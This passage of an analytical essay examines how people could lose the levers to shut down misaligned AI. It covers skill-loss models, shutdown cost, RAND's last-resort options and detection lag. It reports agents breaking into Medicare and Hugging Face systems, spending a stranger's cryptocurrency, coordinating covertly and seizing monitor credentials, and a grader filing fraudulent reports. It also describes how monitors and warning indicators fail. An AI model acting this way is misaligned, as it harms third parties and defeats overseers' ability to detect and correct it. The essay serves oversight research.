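K is the capability of the AI. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a rate set by γ, and social pressure, δ, increases delegation further when others already delegate. As long as K is below 1, the population can settle into either keeping its full capability and delegating nothing, or delegating everything and losing its capability entirely. The dependent state is stable for any value of K, so even a useless AI would keep its users, because they would have no skills left and everyone around them would be using it too.

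The paper's main result is that human capability collapses once K passes a threshold of about 0.85. Park and colleagues found this threshold by simulating 100 people over 200 steps. It does not follow from their equations, in which the independent state survives until K reaches 1. The simulation includes random variation, which tips individuals into dependence sooner. Average capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but was 0.594 when K was 0.85 and 0.162 when K was 0.90. The threshold is the value of K at which capability falls most steeply, and it moved between 0.82 and 0.92 as the researchers varied their other assumptions.

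The evidence for the threshold is thin. For each of four skills, the researchers chose β to match a single observed decline. For example, after working with AI for 12 weeks, experienced doctors found 21% fewer growths in colonoscopies done without it. With one observation and one adjustable rate, the model was certain to fit. A broader test used school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fitted these well with only three parameters, but the test used internet adoption in place of AI, and scores change for many other reasons. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data support their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

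They also measured K by comparing AI systems with human experts on four professional benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, and its successor GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in April 2025. If these scores described real work, whole professions would have been heading for collapse for more than three years. The researchers treat the scores as upper limits, because benchmarks can overstate what a system does in practice.

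Most of the irreversibility in Park and colleagues' model comes from their assumptions, although they say it emerges from the mathematics. They assume that people learn in proportion to what they already know, and they chose the value of ε, which determines how quickly a population can start again from nothing. A society with textbooks, recordings and a few surviving experts might start again much faster.

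Even with these assumptions, the equation doesn't produce the centuries-long recovery the paper describes. If AI disappears, D is zero and capability grows from any starting point. Growth is slow at first, but each gain speeds up the next. Solving the equation shows that a population starting from zero regains half its capability in about 4.6/α, while the paper gives a timescale of 1/(αε), or 100/α. In the paper's own simulations, reducing ε by a factor of 25, from 0.25 to 0.01, lengthened recovery only from 28 time units to 78. With the rates that fitted the school scores, a population that delegated everything would take more than three times as long to lose 99% of its capability as to regain half of it.

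People remain dependent in this model mainly because they go back to AI whenever it is available. If a government shut it down and kept it off, their skills would return, but they would have to manage without AI in the meantime. The more they had forgotten, the longer this would take and the harder the shutdown would be on them. Regular practice shortens the recovery. In a simulation with K at 0.90, making people work without AI one day in five nearly doubled their capability, from 0.159 to 0.305, though they still lost more than two-thirds of their original capability.

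The model also leaves out equipment. A retrained operator can't run a water plant by hand if the engineers who automated it removed the manual valves. Missing equipment could make recovery slower than the equations predict, while good records could make it faster.

### A rule for shutting down

An official who is unsure whether AI-run firms are misaligned has to weigh a certain cost against a possible catastrophe. Let p be the official's credence, meaning the probability they assign to misalignment, L the loss that a shutdown would avoid if they are right, and C the cost of the shutdown. The simplest rule is to shut down if

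p × L > C

The credence required is therefore C/L. Suppose the loss, L, is 100 units, and the cost of the shutdown, C, is 0.5 units in year 0 and doubles every year as people come to rely on the firms. Suppose also that the official grows steadily more worried as evidence of misalignment accumulates.

| Year | Cost of shutdown | Credence required | Official's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
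| 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 4 | 4% | 3% |
| 4 | 8 | 8% | 7% |
| 5 | 16 | 16% | 10% |

The official follows the rule in every decision and never shuts the firms down, even though by year 5 the official is fifty times more worried than at the start. They come closest in year 4, when a cost just over an eighth lower would have justified a shutdown. If the cost keeps doubling, it passes 100 between years 7 and 8, and from then on even certainty would not justify a shutdown.

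The switch works throughout this example, but the lever is lost because using it comes to cost too much. The result depends on how fast that cost grows. If it rose by 0.5 units a year instead of doubling, it would be 2 units in year 3, and a credence of 3% would be enough to act. Nobody has measured how fast the cost of shutting down AI is growing in any real economy, so the example shows only that the trap is possible.

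An official whose credence is 0.2% in year 0 can't know that it will later rise to 10%. If they knew, they should shut down at once, because a shutdown in year 0 would lose only half a unit and avoid a 10% chance of losing 100. But they would also already have a credence of 10%, because there is no reason to wait for evidence if you know what it will show. A credence of 0.2% makes sense only if the evidence might also turn out to be reassuring.

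Suppose that a single review in year 5 will settle the question as far as anyone can. It has a 1 in 50 chance of raising the official's credence to 10%, and will otherwise lower that credence to zero. The average is 0.2%, which matches the official's credence before the review. A shutdown in year 0 is still not worthwhile, because it would cost 0.5 units to avoid an expected loss of 0.2. Waiting for the review doesn't help, because a shutdown after a bad result would cost 16 units to avoid an expected loss of 10.

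Foresight does justify spending something to stop the cost of a shutdown from growing. If a shutdown in year 5 still cost only 0.5 units, the official would order one after a bad review and come out 9.5 units ahead. A 1 in 50 chance of gaining 9.5 units is worth 0.19 units, so the official should spend up to that much in year 0 on an off-ramp that keeps the cost down, even though they should not spend 0.5 units on an immediate shutdown. The objection is right that a farsighted person would act early, but it supports preparing for a possible shutdown rather than ordering one in year 0.

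Preparation also depends on someone being willing to pay for it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would give up a great deal to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, even when the risk was small. If the planner could not remove the risk completely, they might prefer not to develop the technology at all. But if there is no limit to how much people can benefit from extreme wealth, the planner may accept the risk, though they would still give up a great deal to reduce it.

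No such planner exists, and Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push firms into handing their decisions to AI, much as in the Production Web. A firm that keeps its human staff practised bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits from an affordable shutdown. A minister may likewise fund an off-ramp that only a successor will need. Growiec and Prettner also expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, because AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones, but they don't derive this expectation from their model.

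### Last-resort options

The rule also assumes that a shutdown works. If it has only an even chance of working, the official needs twice the credence, and late measures tend to be less reliable as well as more damaging. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND examined some extreme examples of such measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumed that a hostile AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and threatened both human welfare and the survival of the US government. He asked what the United States could do about it alone and at short notice.

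One option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer found that nobody can be sure how well this would work, because buildings shield the equipment inside them. The pulse could do enormous damage to power grids and communications that people would need to survive and fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. He concluded that the option would make sense only if it harmed the AI more than it harmed humanity, and that it might not be viable at all.

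Another option is to shut down the global internet, so that copies of the AI cannot spread or coordinate. The internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is probably infeasible, especially for one country. A partial shutdown would still disrupt finance, public safety and the control of infrastructure. It would also leave existing copies of the AI running, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet.

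The last option is to release other AI programs to hunt the hostile one or use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer thought this more likely to work and less destructive, but the programs are speculative, and people might lose control of them too. A program under tight human control might be too constrained to defeat the hostile one.

Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, even if the threat is clear and governments accept great damage. He recommended planning with other countries beforehand and, above all, preventing the situation from arising. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which he noted would probably be better wherever officials can identify the targets. His findings therefore apply after the AI has spread too widely for local measures, and they don't show that every late response must fail.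 They do suggest that people who decide against an ordinary power cut because it would do too much harm may later have to choose among far more harmful measures.

### Self-sufficient AI

Vermeer also assumed that the hostile AI could survive without human maintainers. No existing system can, which limits how AI-run firms could respond to a shutdown. If the police shut a gas valve and post a guard, the firm has to find people willing to reopen it. People also have to build and install a new transformer if lightning destroys one. Machines that could do all this work themselves could undo a shutdown or outlast people's refusal to help them.

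In a Planned Obsolescence post at the start of 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone to replace vaguer terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). She defines a population of AI systems as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its physical equipment, so a model capable of running power stations doesn't qualify if people still run them.

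To avoid shutting down, self-sufficient AI systems would have to repair their own power plants, buildings and robots. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. Over longer periods, they would have to replace exhausted materials, cope with their own pollution and protect themselves against disasters such as solar storms. Cotra accepts that today's systems are nowhere near this, but she thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

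She chose this milestone partly because of its connection with extinction. An AI that killed everyone before it could sustain itself would soon stop working. That dependence gives some protection against a system that plans ahead and wants to survive. It gives much less against the Production Web, where each company pursues its own output and none checks whether the whole network could keep running without people.

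### The disagreement over robots

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks Cotra's dates are far too early. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the two in the magazine Asterisk, sets out their reasons. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

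Lee bases his case on the physical limits of robots. They can dance, but they struggle to pick up an object without crushing it because they lack the human hand's many touch sensors and fine control. A human body can also work for decades and heal from cuts, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is not worth buying. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots.

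Lee draws on experience with simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he reported on small wheeled robots that delivered lunches at a university, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company that runs them has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough as far as he can tell. Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but the company then needed years to deal with the rest.

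Cotra thinks poor control holds robots back more than poor hardware does. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and better AI could make those robots useful quickly. If production then doubled every year, the numbers would soon be large. She also thinks very advanced AI might bypass robots by inventing small, biology-based machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades.

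They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know which settings keep a particular machine running. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI systems on this work because chip production is a bottleneck, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

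Neither can settle the question with existing evidence, but they largely agree on what evidence would settle it. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots cost, and how well their hands work or how easily people can repair them. Lee considers humanoid robots the crucial sign. If companies mostly buy specialised machines and hire people to carry parts and make repairs, production could grow enormously while the machines still depended on people for the last 1% of the work.

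### How fast an automated economy could grow

Lee's doubts about scale concern how quickly machines can make more machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The latest full set covers 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. In his model, he replaced human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy can manufacture like anything else. He calculated the fastest rate at which the economy could expand if it used its output to build more of itself. If machines build new ones at a rate of about 70% of their stock per year, and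 each new machine starts building immediately, the stock doubles in about a year.

In Binder's automated economy, factories build the workers, so the economy would double every 20 months even if people consumed half its output. Allowing for construction time, the fastest doubling time is still well under two years. Today's economy cannot grow this fast because new factories would have no workers. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

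These rates apply once automation is complete. If AGI arrived today, there would be few robots and too few machine tools to make more. Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

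The calculation assumes no new technology, which probably makes it too cautious. It also assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work and that it could do physical work with fairly simple robots. Lee disputes the assumption about robots. Binder replies in effect that people have farmed and welded with hook-shaped artificial hands, and that engineers could redesign workplaces for machines. He also found that making robots and chips ten times more expensive would hardly change the growth rate. A robot that wears out ten times as fast costs roughly ten times as much to keep in service, so this finding partly answers Lee's point about repairs, but it doesn't address jobs that no robot can do at all.

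If Binder is right, waiting becomes dangerous for people who hold physical levers, because a shutdown of every factory would have to cover about four times as much industry after two years. A country that stopped on its own would also fall behind. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, including weapons. Such an economy would also need few soldiers, which would weaken the influence that Kulveit and colleagues think citizens have over their governments today.

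### Losing leverage before self-sufficiency

Cotra says that AI systems might take over the world and keep control while still needing people for important physical work. They would not need everyone's consent, only the help of enough people to do that work. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, the systems could rely on a small group who had been bribed, threatened or persuaded to help.

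The skills of those people matter as well as their number. In the debate, Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he believes it would take tens of millions of workers and hopes they would refuse. Specialists who strike today are hard to replace, but if the AI had the expertise and needed people only for manual work, almost any adult could take a striker's place.

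Automating other work would make it easier to replace workers who walk out. Binder considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. People whose other work has disappeared could take on the remaining task, he argues, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. His argument is about growth, but the same supply of workers would also weaken the bargaining position of those doing the remaining task. Every factory would stop if they all walked out, but many unemployed people would be waiting for each job.

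Lee's objection about geography makes this less likely. A mine in Chile needs someone in Chile, and a broken cable needs someone who can climb that pole. If the last human tasks are scattered across thousands of places, AI-run firms would need people to cooperate in all of them, so a handful of collaborators would not be enough. For the same reason, Lee doubts the number of people needed could fall to thousands before it falls to zero.

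A small workforce could also help a government. If a country's chip factories relied on 1,000 technicians, officials could order the technicians to stay at home, which would be easier than organising a strike by ten million people. Much would depend on who reached the technicians first, and on whether the government still wanted to stop the firms.

The outcome also depends on how long each side can last without the other. Cotra's definition requires the machines to survive indefinitely, but a firm resisting a shutdown only has to outlast the public. Suppose AI-run firms deliver food to cities that hold enough for two weeks, and the firms could operate for a year without human workers before breakdowns stopped them. The firms would be far from self-sufficient, but people would have to give in first unless they could take over the deliveries. Lost skills would make that harder, so people's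 dependence on AI also weakens whatever leverage they have over it.

People might still be able to stop self-sufficient machines. Cotra's test is whether the machines could survive if people were gone, which is easier than surviving while people try to stop them. A determined police force could still cut the electricity to a self-sufficient network that had no weapons and was housed in a few hundred known buildings. People could lose their leverage well before the machines become self-sufficient, or keep some of it for a while afterwards.

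Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, count the people it needs and track how that number changes. She guesses that it is now in the tens of millions. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still help with some tasks, and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace. During that period, a government could threaten to withdraw its workers without knowing whether the firms still needed them.

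## How long misalignment can stay unseen

The official in the shutdown example grew more worried each year because evidence kept arriving. In practice, several things have to happen before officials accept evidence of misalignment. After an AI system misbehaves, someone has to notice that something is wrong and work out that the system caused it. The company running the system then has to tell the people affected or the public, and officials with authority to act have to believe the account. The detection lag is the time from the misbehaviour to that belief.

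Several incidents in 2026 left enough dated records to measure parts of this lag. They involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The best documented one took place on an Australian government website.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public files. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

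OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. The agency's analysts began testing the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

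The process took 92 days. Up to 54 of them passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 more before it told the agency, and nine inside the Australian government. A 15-day reporting duty like the one in a current US bill would have saved about two weeks if the 15 days had started on 12 August. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Anthony Albanese's criticism of OpenAI's delay. But the longest delay came before OpenAI's security team had anything to report, and Services Australia apparently learned of the breach only from the email.

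### Delays in other cases

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents on a disclosure page by 16 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The table below lists the incidents with the clearest dates, including two that became public in other ways.

| Case | When it happened | When OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | When the public learned | Total delay |
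|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | From 10 July | 20 July | 21 July | 11 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | By 24 September | About 14 weeks |
| Takeover of a German wiki | May | Weeks before the public, according to staff | By 7 September | At least 3 months |
| Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October | About 16 weeks |
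| False reports by an AI system that grades other models | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October | 10 days at most |

The October case was found within days, which probably reflects some progress, since OpenAI has extended its monitoring. But a list compiled in mid-October can include only the October incidents that were found that quickly. Any that take three months to find will not appear until January.

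These cases all come from OpenAI, largely because it has published so many. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. Outsiders rarely find such incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 that METR gathered from public documents, all of them published by Anthropic or OpenAI, and only two that companies shared anonymously. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, points out that one of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased, so neither the public nor the government knew it existed. The true average lag is probably longer than these cases suggest, because nobody can measure it for incidents that haven't been found.

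### What lengthens each step

How soon anyone notices misalignment depends mostly on whether a monitor is running. OpenAI uses AI systems to read other models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. According to AiNews, one such monitor flags misbehaviour by the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes. But these monitors did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had already improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

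People can also notice odd behavior without understanding it. One OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the same activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. The people who led the response did not know about the message board, so they repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents four days later, when different people in the company had known parts of the story for almost two months.

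Outsiders have a harder time working out who is running an agent. The German wiki's administrator was deleting the agents' pages by 19 June, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, but the public did not learn whose agents they were until about eleven weeks later. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* credits two outside researchers, who found 15,000 edits by searching the internet. They could link the edits to OpenAI partly because some of the traffic came from the company's own addresses. An agent working through an ordinary cloud account might not be traceable in this way.

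Disclosure depends on how a company classifies what it has found. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and announced its role the day after discovering it. It did not announce the wiki incident because it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", according to a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE. OpenAI also said in the statement that it had considered the wiki incident similar to examples it had already shared (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Unnamed employees, however, told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, Fortune (2026) reported, though OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes six incidents that the company published later in September under a new disclosure policy.

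Officials then have to believe the report. The Australian agency needed only two working days once it started, because its testers could check whether the weakness was real. A report that a company has gradually stopped serving its customers would be much harder to check.

### Attribution in a simulated crisis

RAND has tested what officials might do before they know who is responsible for an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that simulated the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. About a third of the fifty participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

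At the start of the game, a cyberattack has struck vehicles, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. A week later in the game, the participants learn that AI agents acting without human control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

Before participants knew who was responsible, they considered incompatible responses. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government that blamed China by mistake could therefore lose the partner it needed most. Participants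 found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

The exercise does not show how long attribution would take, because its designers gave participants the answer after a week. Smith and colleagues note that the US government has limited means of monitoring an AI system's behaviour and would need information from the owners of the affected networks. Participants also knew from the start that something terrible had happened, whereas in a gradual failure officials would first have to agree that something was wrong.

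### Slow drift

Misalignment of a firm or an economy may involve no single, clear violation, such as an agent breaking into a server. A food company run by AI might serve its customers slightly worse each year without making any decision that anyone would call a breach.

OpenAI found a small example of drift when it investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. Over one training run, its models had increasingly tried certain elaborate forms of cheating, and forbidden communication between agents had also become more common. Researchers saw these trends only when they went back over the records. Scientific American reports that OpenAI has since added monitoring that assesses an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step alone. This can catch a pattern within one task, but in a drifting economy the pattern would be spread across millions of tasks at thousands of firms.

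Slow trends are also hard to separate from ordinary variation. Suppose a regulator scores how well a company serves the public, and the true score falls by one point a year. Each annual reading also contains random error, with a standard deviation of four points. Statisticians often treat a trend as real when it is at least twice its standard error. With n annual readings, the standard error of the trend is

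4 × √(12 / (n³ − n))

The expected trend passes the test only at the tenth reading. Quarterly readings with the same random error would shorten the wait to about six years. If the decline were half as fast, the regulator would need about 15 annual readings. These figures also assume that the regulator chose the right thing to measure before the decline began.

That assumption is demanding, because people judge firms by results they can measure. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a hypothetical AI system that distributes humanitarian aid. The system shortens its delivery times by neglecting the people who are hardest to reach, so anyone who looked only at those times would think it was improving.

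The report also describes a real experiment in which researchers trained an AI system to collect a coin in a simple video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the system ran past it to the right. The system had learned to go right rather than to seek the coin, and its training score could not have revealed this because both goals led to the same place. A firm's accounts could hide a similar gap as long as profit and public benefit went together. Sales figures and customer surveys would reveal the gap only after the two had diverged, and might never reveal it if the firm learned to influence those measures, as in Christiano's story.

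### Automated monitoring

No human workforce could read billions of agent runs, so automated monitors are already indispensable. When OpenAI used AI systems to review millions of conversations with its models, the systems also found some faults that users apparently could not detect. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's rules for its models. Mood would be a poor guide in the Production Web scenario, though, because customers there are delighted until very late.

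Automated monitors can have faults of their own. In one incident Forlini describes, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, and the AI system that graded its work marked some of the resulting answers correct and others wrong. Rewarding such answers can make misbehaviour more common, because a model tends to repeat whatever earns a good grade in training. In the October case, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents also obtained credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool during the Hugging Face incident.

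Adding more AI systems does not necessarily produce more checking. When several people could deal with a problem, each may leave it to the others, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Teams of AI agents might do the same.

In an automated economy, a purchasing agent, an accounting agent and an auditing agent might each see part of a problem and assume that another would report it. Even an agent that objects may not stop the others. OpenAI found that some agents that came across the Hugging Face intrusion called it unethical and declined to take part, but the others carried on.

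Today's monitors can also catch misalignment in an agent's written reasoning, because agents often write down their doubts before they misbehave. The model that spent a stranger's cryptocurrency first questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the owner had effectively abandoned the money. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research showing that models do not always write down the reasoning they actually use. Written reasoning may also become less accurate. Monitors would then have to infer misalignment from actions alone, and would probably take longer to detect it.

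### Alarms that stop informing anyone

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor reads 10 million agent runs a month, 100 of which contain serious misbehaviour. It catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless runs. Staff then receive about 10,000 false alarms along with the 99 real ones. They will learn that almost every alarm is false, and it would be disastrous if they dismissed the few real ones as well.

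How much an alarm should change someone's mind depends on how much more often it sounds when something is wrong:

odds after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm if misaligned) / P(alarm if sound)

An auditor that always reports a problem at misaligned firms, but also reports one at 95% of sound firms, should barely affect an official's view. If the official thinks there is a 1% chance that a firm is misaligned, the auditor's report should raise that to about 1.05%. This is how the sceptical auditors in Christiano's story become useless even though they are right. To make them useful again, somebody would have to reduce the false alarms or give officials a way to check individual reports.

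People can also get used to true alarms. Commenting on OpenAI's account of misbehaviour by its models, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, "We have become numb to all this." He thought people now expected models to be misaligned and reacted only when the misalignment caused a practical problem. This is one commentator's impression, but the decision to let the test continue on 27 June is consistent with it.

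To make inaction harder, OpenAI now requires staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They no longer need proof of danger first. The rule works because pausing a test causes little disruption. A company whose agents were managing hospital supplies would be under pressure to reserve the most severe category for very few alerts.

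### Warning indicators

IST has proposed a more systematic way to interpret such evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to warn of attacks. Analysts decide beforehand which developments would suggest that a threat is approaching, then record each one they observe. For loss of control over AI, the report lists seven indicators:

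- **Scheming:** the system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** it creates false beliefs by lying or leaving out important facts.
- **Self-preservation:** it resists shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, data or help beyond its permissions.
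- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues the wrong goal, as in CoinRun.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** its alignment gradually deteriorates during use.

The evidence then determines a warning level from 0 to 5. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 includes repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. Signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, measurable harm, and three or more indicators in a single case. At level 5, people's means of control have fundamentally failed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say what the current level is.

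The Hugging Face intrusion shows how hard it can be to choose a level on a scale that separates tests from real use. The intrusion began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but the agents harmed another company's working systems, which suggests a much higher level.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that warnings may come too late. Future systems may fail in ways that nobody has listed, companies may already have deployed them widely by level 4, and the systems may act faster than people can respond. They expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI systems accumulate influence over social and economic life. All seven indicators describe how AI systems behave, and none measures that influence. People could lose control even if every system in an economy correctly followed its local instructions, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, and the warning level could stay at 0 throughout.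 Detecting this would require different measures, such as how many people could still run an essential service without AI.

### Economic growth as a warning

Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return could come years before world GDP starts to grow noticeably faster. He accepts that it could also come years after.

He begins by observing that faster growth and a point of no return would both result from advances in AI. Each requires certain capabilities and follows them after some delay. Anyone who expects the two to happen at the same time has to explain why the capabilities and delays should match.

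Kokotajlo offers several reasons why a point of no return might come before AI speeds up the world economy. To speed up growth, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a single system to advise it in secret. Companies need years to design products and build factories, while a political struggle can end sooner. An unaligned system might not need to seize power if it could persuade the authorities to ignore the people warning about it. Governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, so it would add little to GDP.

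He finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for others to reverse this. Yet world economic growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Parts of Europe were already growing unusually fast, however, which weakens the example. Britain's population took about five centuries to double before 1500, then more than doubled in the next two centuries. Someone watching the leading countries might have noticed the change earlier than someone watching the world total.

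One objection is that GDP, though imperfect, is concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo prefers a vaguer measure that tracks the right thing. Another objection is that profitable uses of AI should appear before disaster does, so people could watch the value of AI companies. He agrees that these valuations would be a much better guide than GDP, since investors can react to expected output before it exists.

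The strongest objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a point of no return, so growth should speed up first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth requires automating an unusually large share of human work, perhaps 30%. By then, AI might also be able to cause a point of no return, and it needs only one way to do so. This reply shows that a point of no return could come before faster growth, but not that this order is likely.

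The argument is weaker for the Production Web than for a political takeover. People come to depend on Critch's companies because the companies produce so much, and production on that scale would show up in GDP. But Binder estimates that total output would take several years to double even after AI can do all human cognitive work, so an observer could at first mistake the growth for an ordinary boom.

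Even an unmistakable jump in GDP would be poor evidence of misalignment, because growth would also speed up if the companies were serving people well. Officials could conclude only that AI had become economically powerful. They would probably be pleased, and voters who were getting richer would have less reason to demand an investigation.

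## Do the levers fail before the problem is visible?

If an automated economy makes people richer while it stops serving them, they could lose the means of stopping it during years when every figure looks good. Critch, Christiano and Kulveit all fear something like this. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Competition keeps pushing companies and governments to hand work to AI, so people depend on it more and more.
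2. When AI-run firms slowly stop serving people, the results that people measure stay good for a long time.
3. Institutions respond slowly even after they see a problem.
4. Therefore people lose some or all of the levers before they can complete an effective response.

Rising dependence means that a lever will eventually become too damaging to use, and hidden harm and slow institutions mean that the response will finish late. But a late response can still arrive before the lever is lost if dependence grows slowly enough, so these points alone do not show that the levers fail first. The argument also has to show that seeing the problem and responding to it together take longer than losing the lever. Nobody has measured all three durations in any economy, so that claim rests on stories and on examples with invented numbers.

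### Competition and dependence

Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Slow producers lose business to fast ones, whoever they are.

There is evidence that people delegate more as they get used to AI. In February 2026, Anthropic studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grew with experience. Agents were still rare in other fields, as the title indicates. These programmers could have gone back to writing code themselves, so the study shows growing delegation rather than dependence.

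*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "missing junior loop", in which companies automate the routine work that beginners used to learn from, and years later have too few experts to check what the machines do. In Park and colleagues' model of skill loss, a perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run, because it never breaks down and so they have no reason to practise. Both results are theoretical, but they suggest that the reliability that helps sell an AI system also makes it harder to do without.

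Christiano accepts that competition will automate companies but doubts that it will push human interests aside. He argues that serving people costs a firm very little, so firms that do it will fall behind competitors very slowly. He estimated that if one owner reinvested 95% of their income and spent the rest on human purposes, while the average owner reinvested 99%, the first owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, the loss is about a third.

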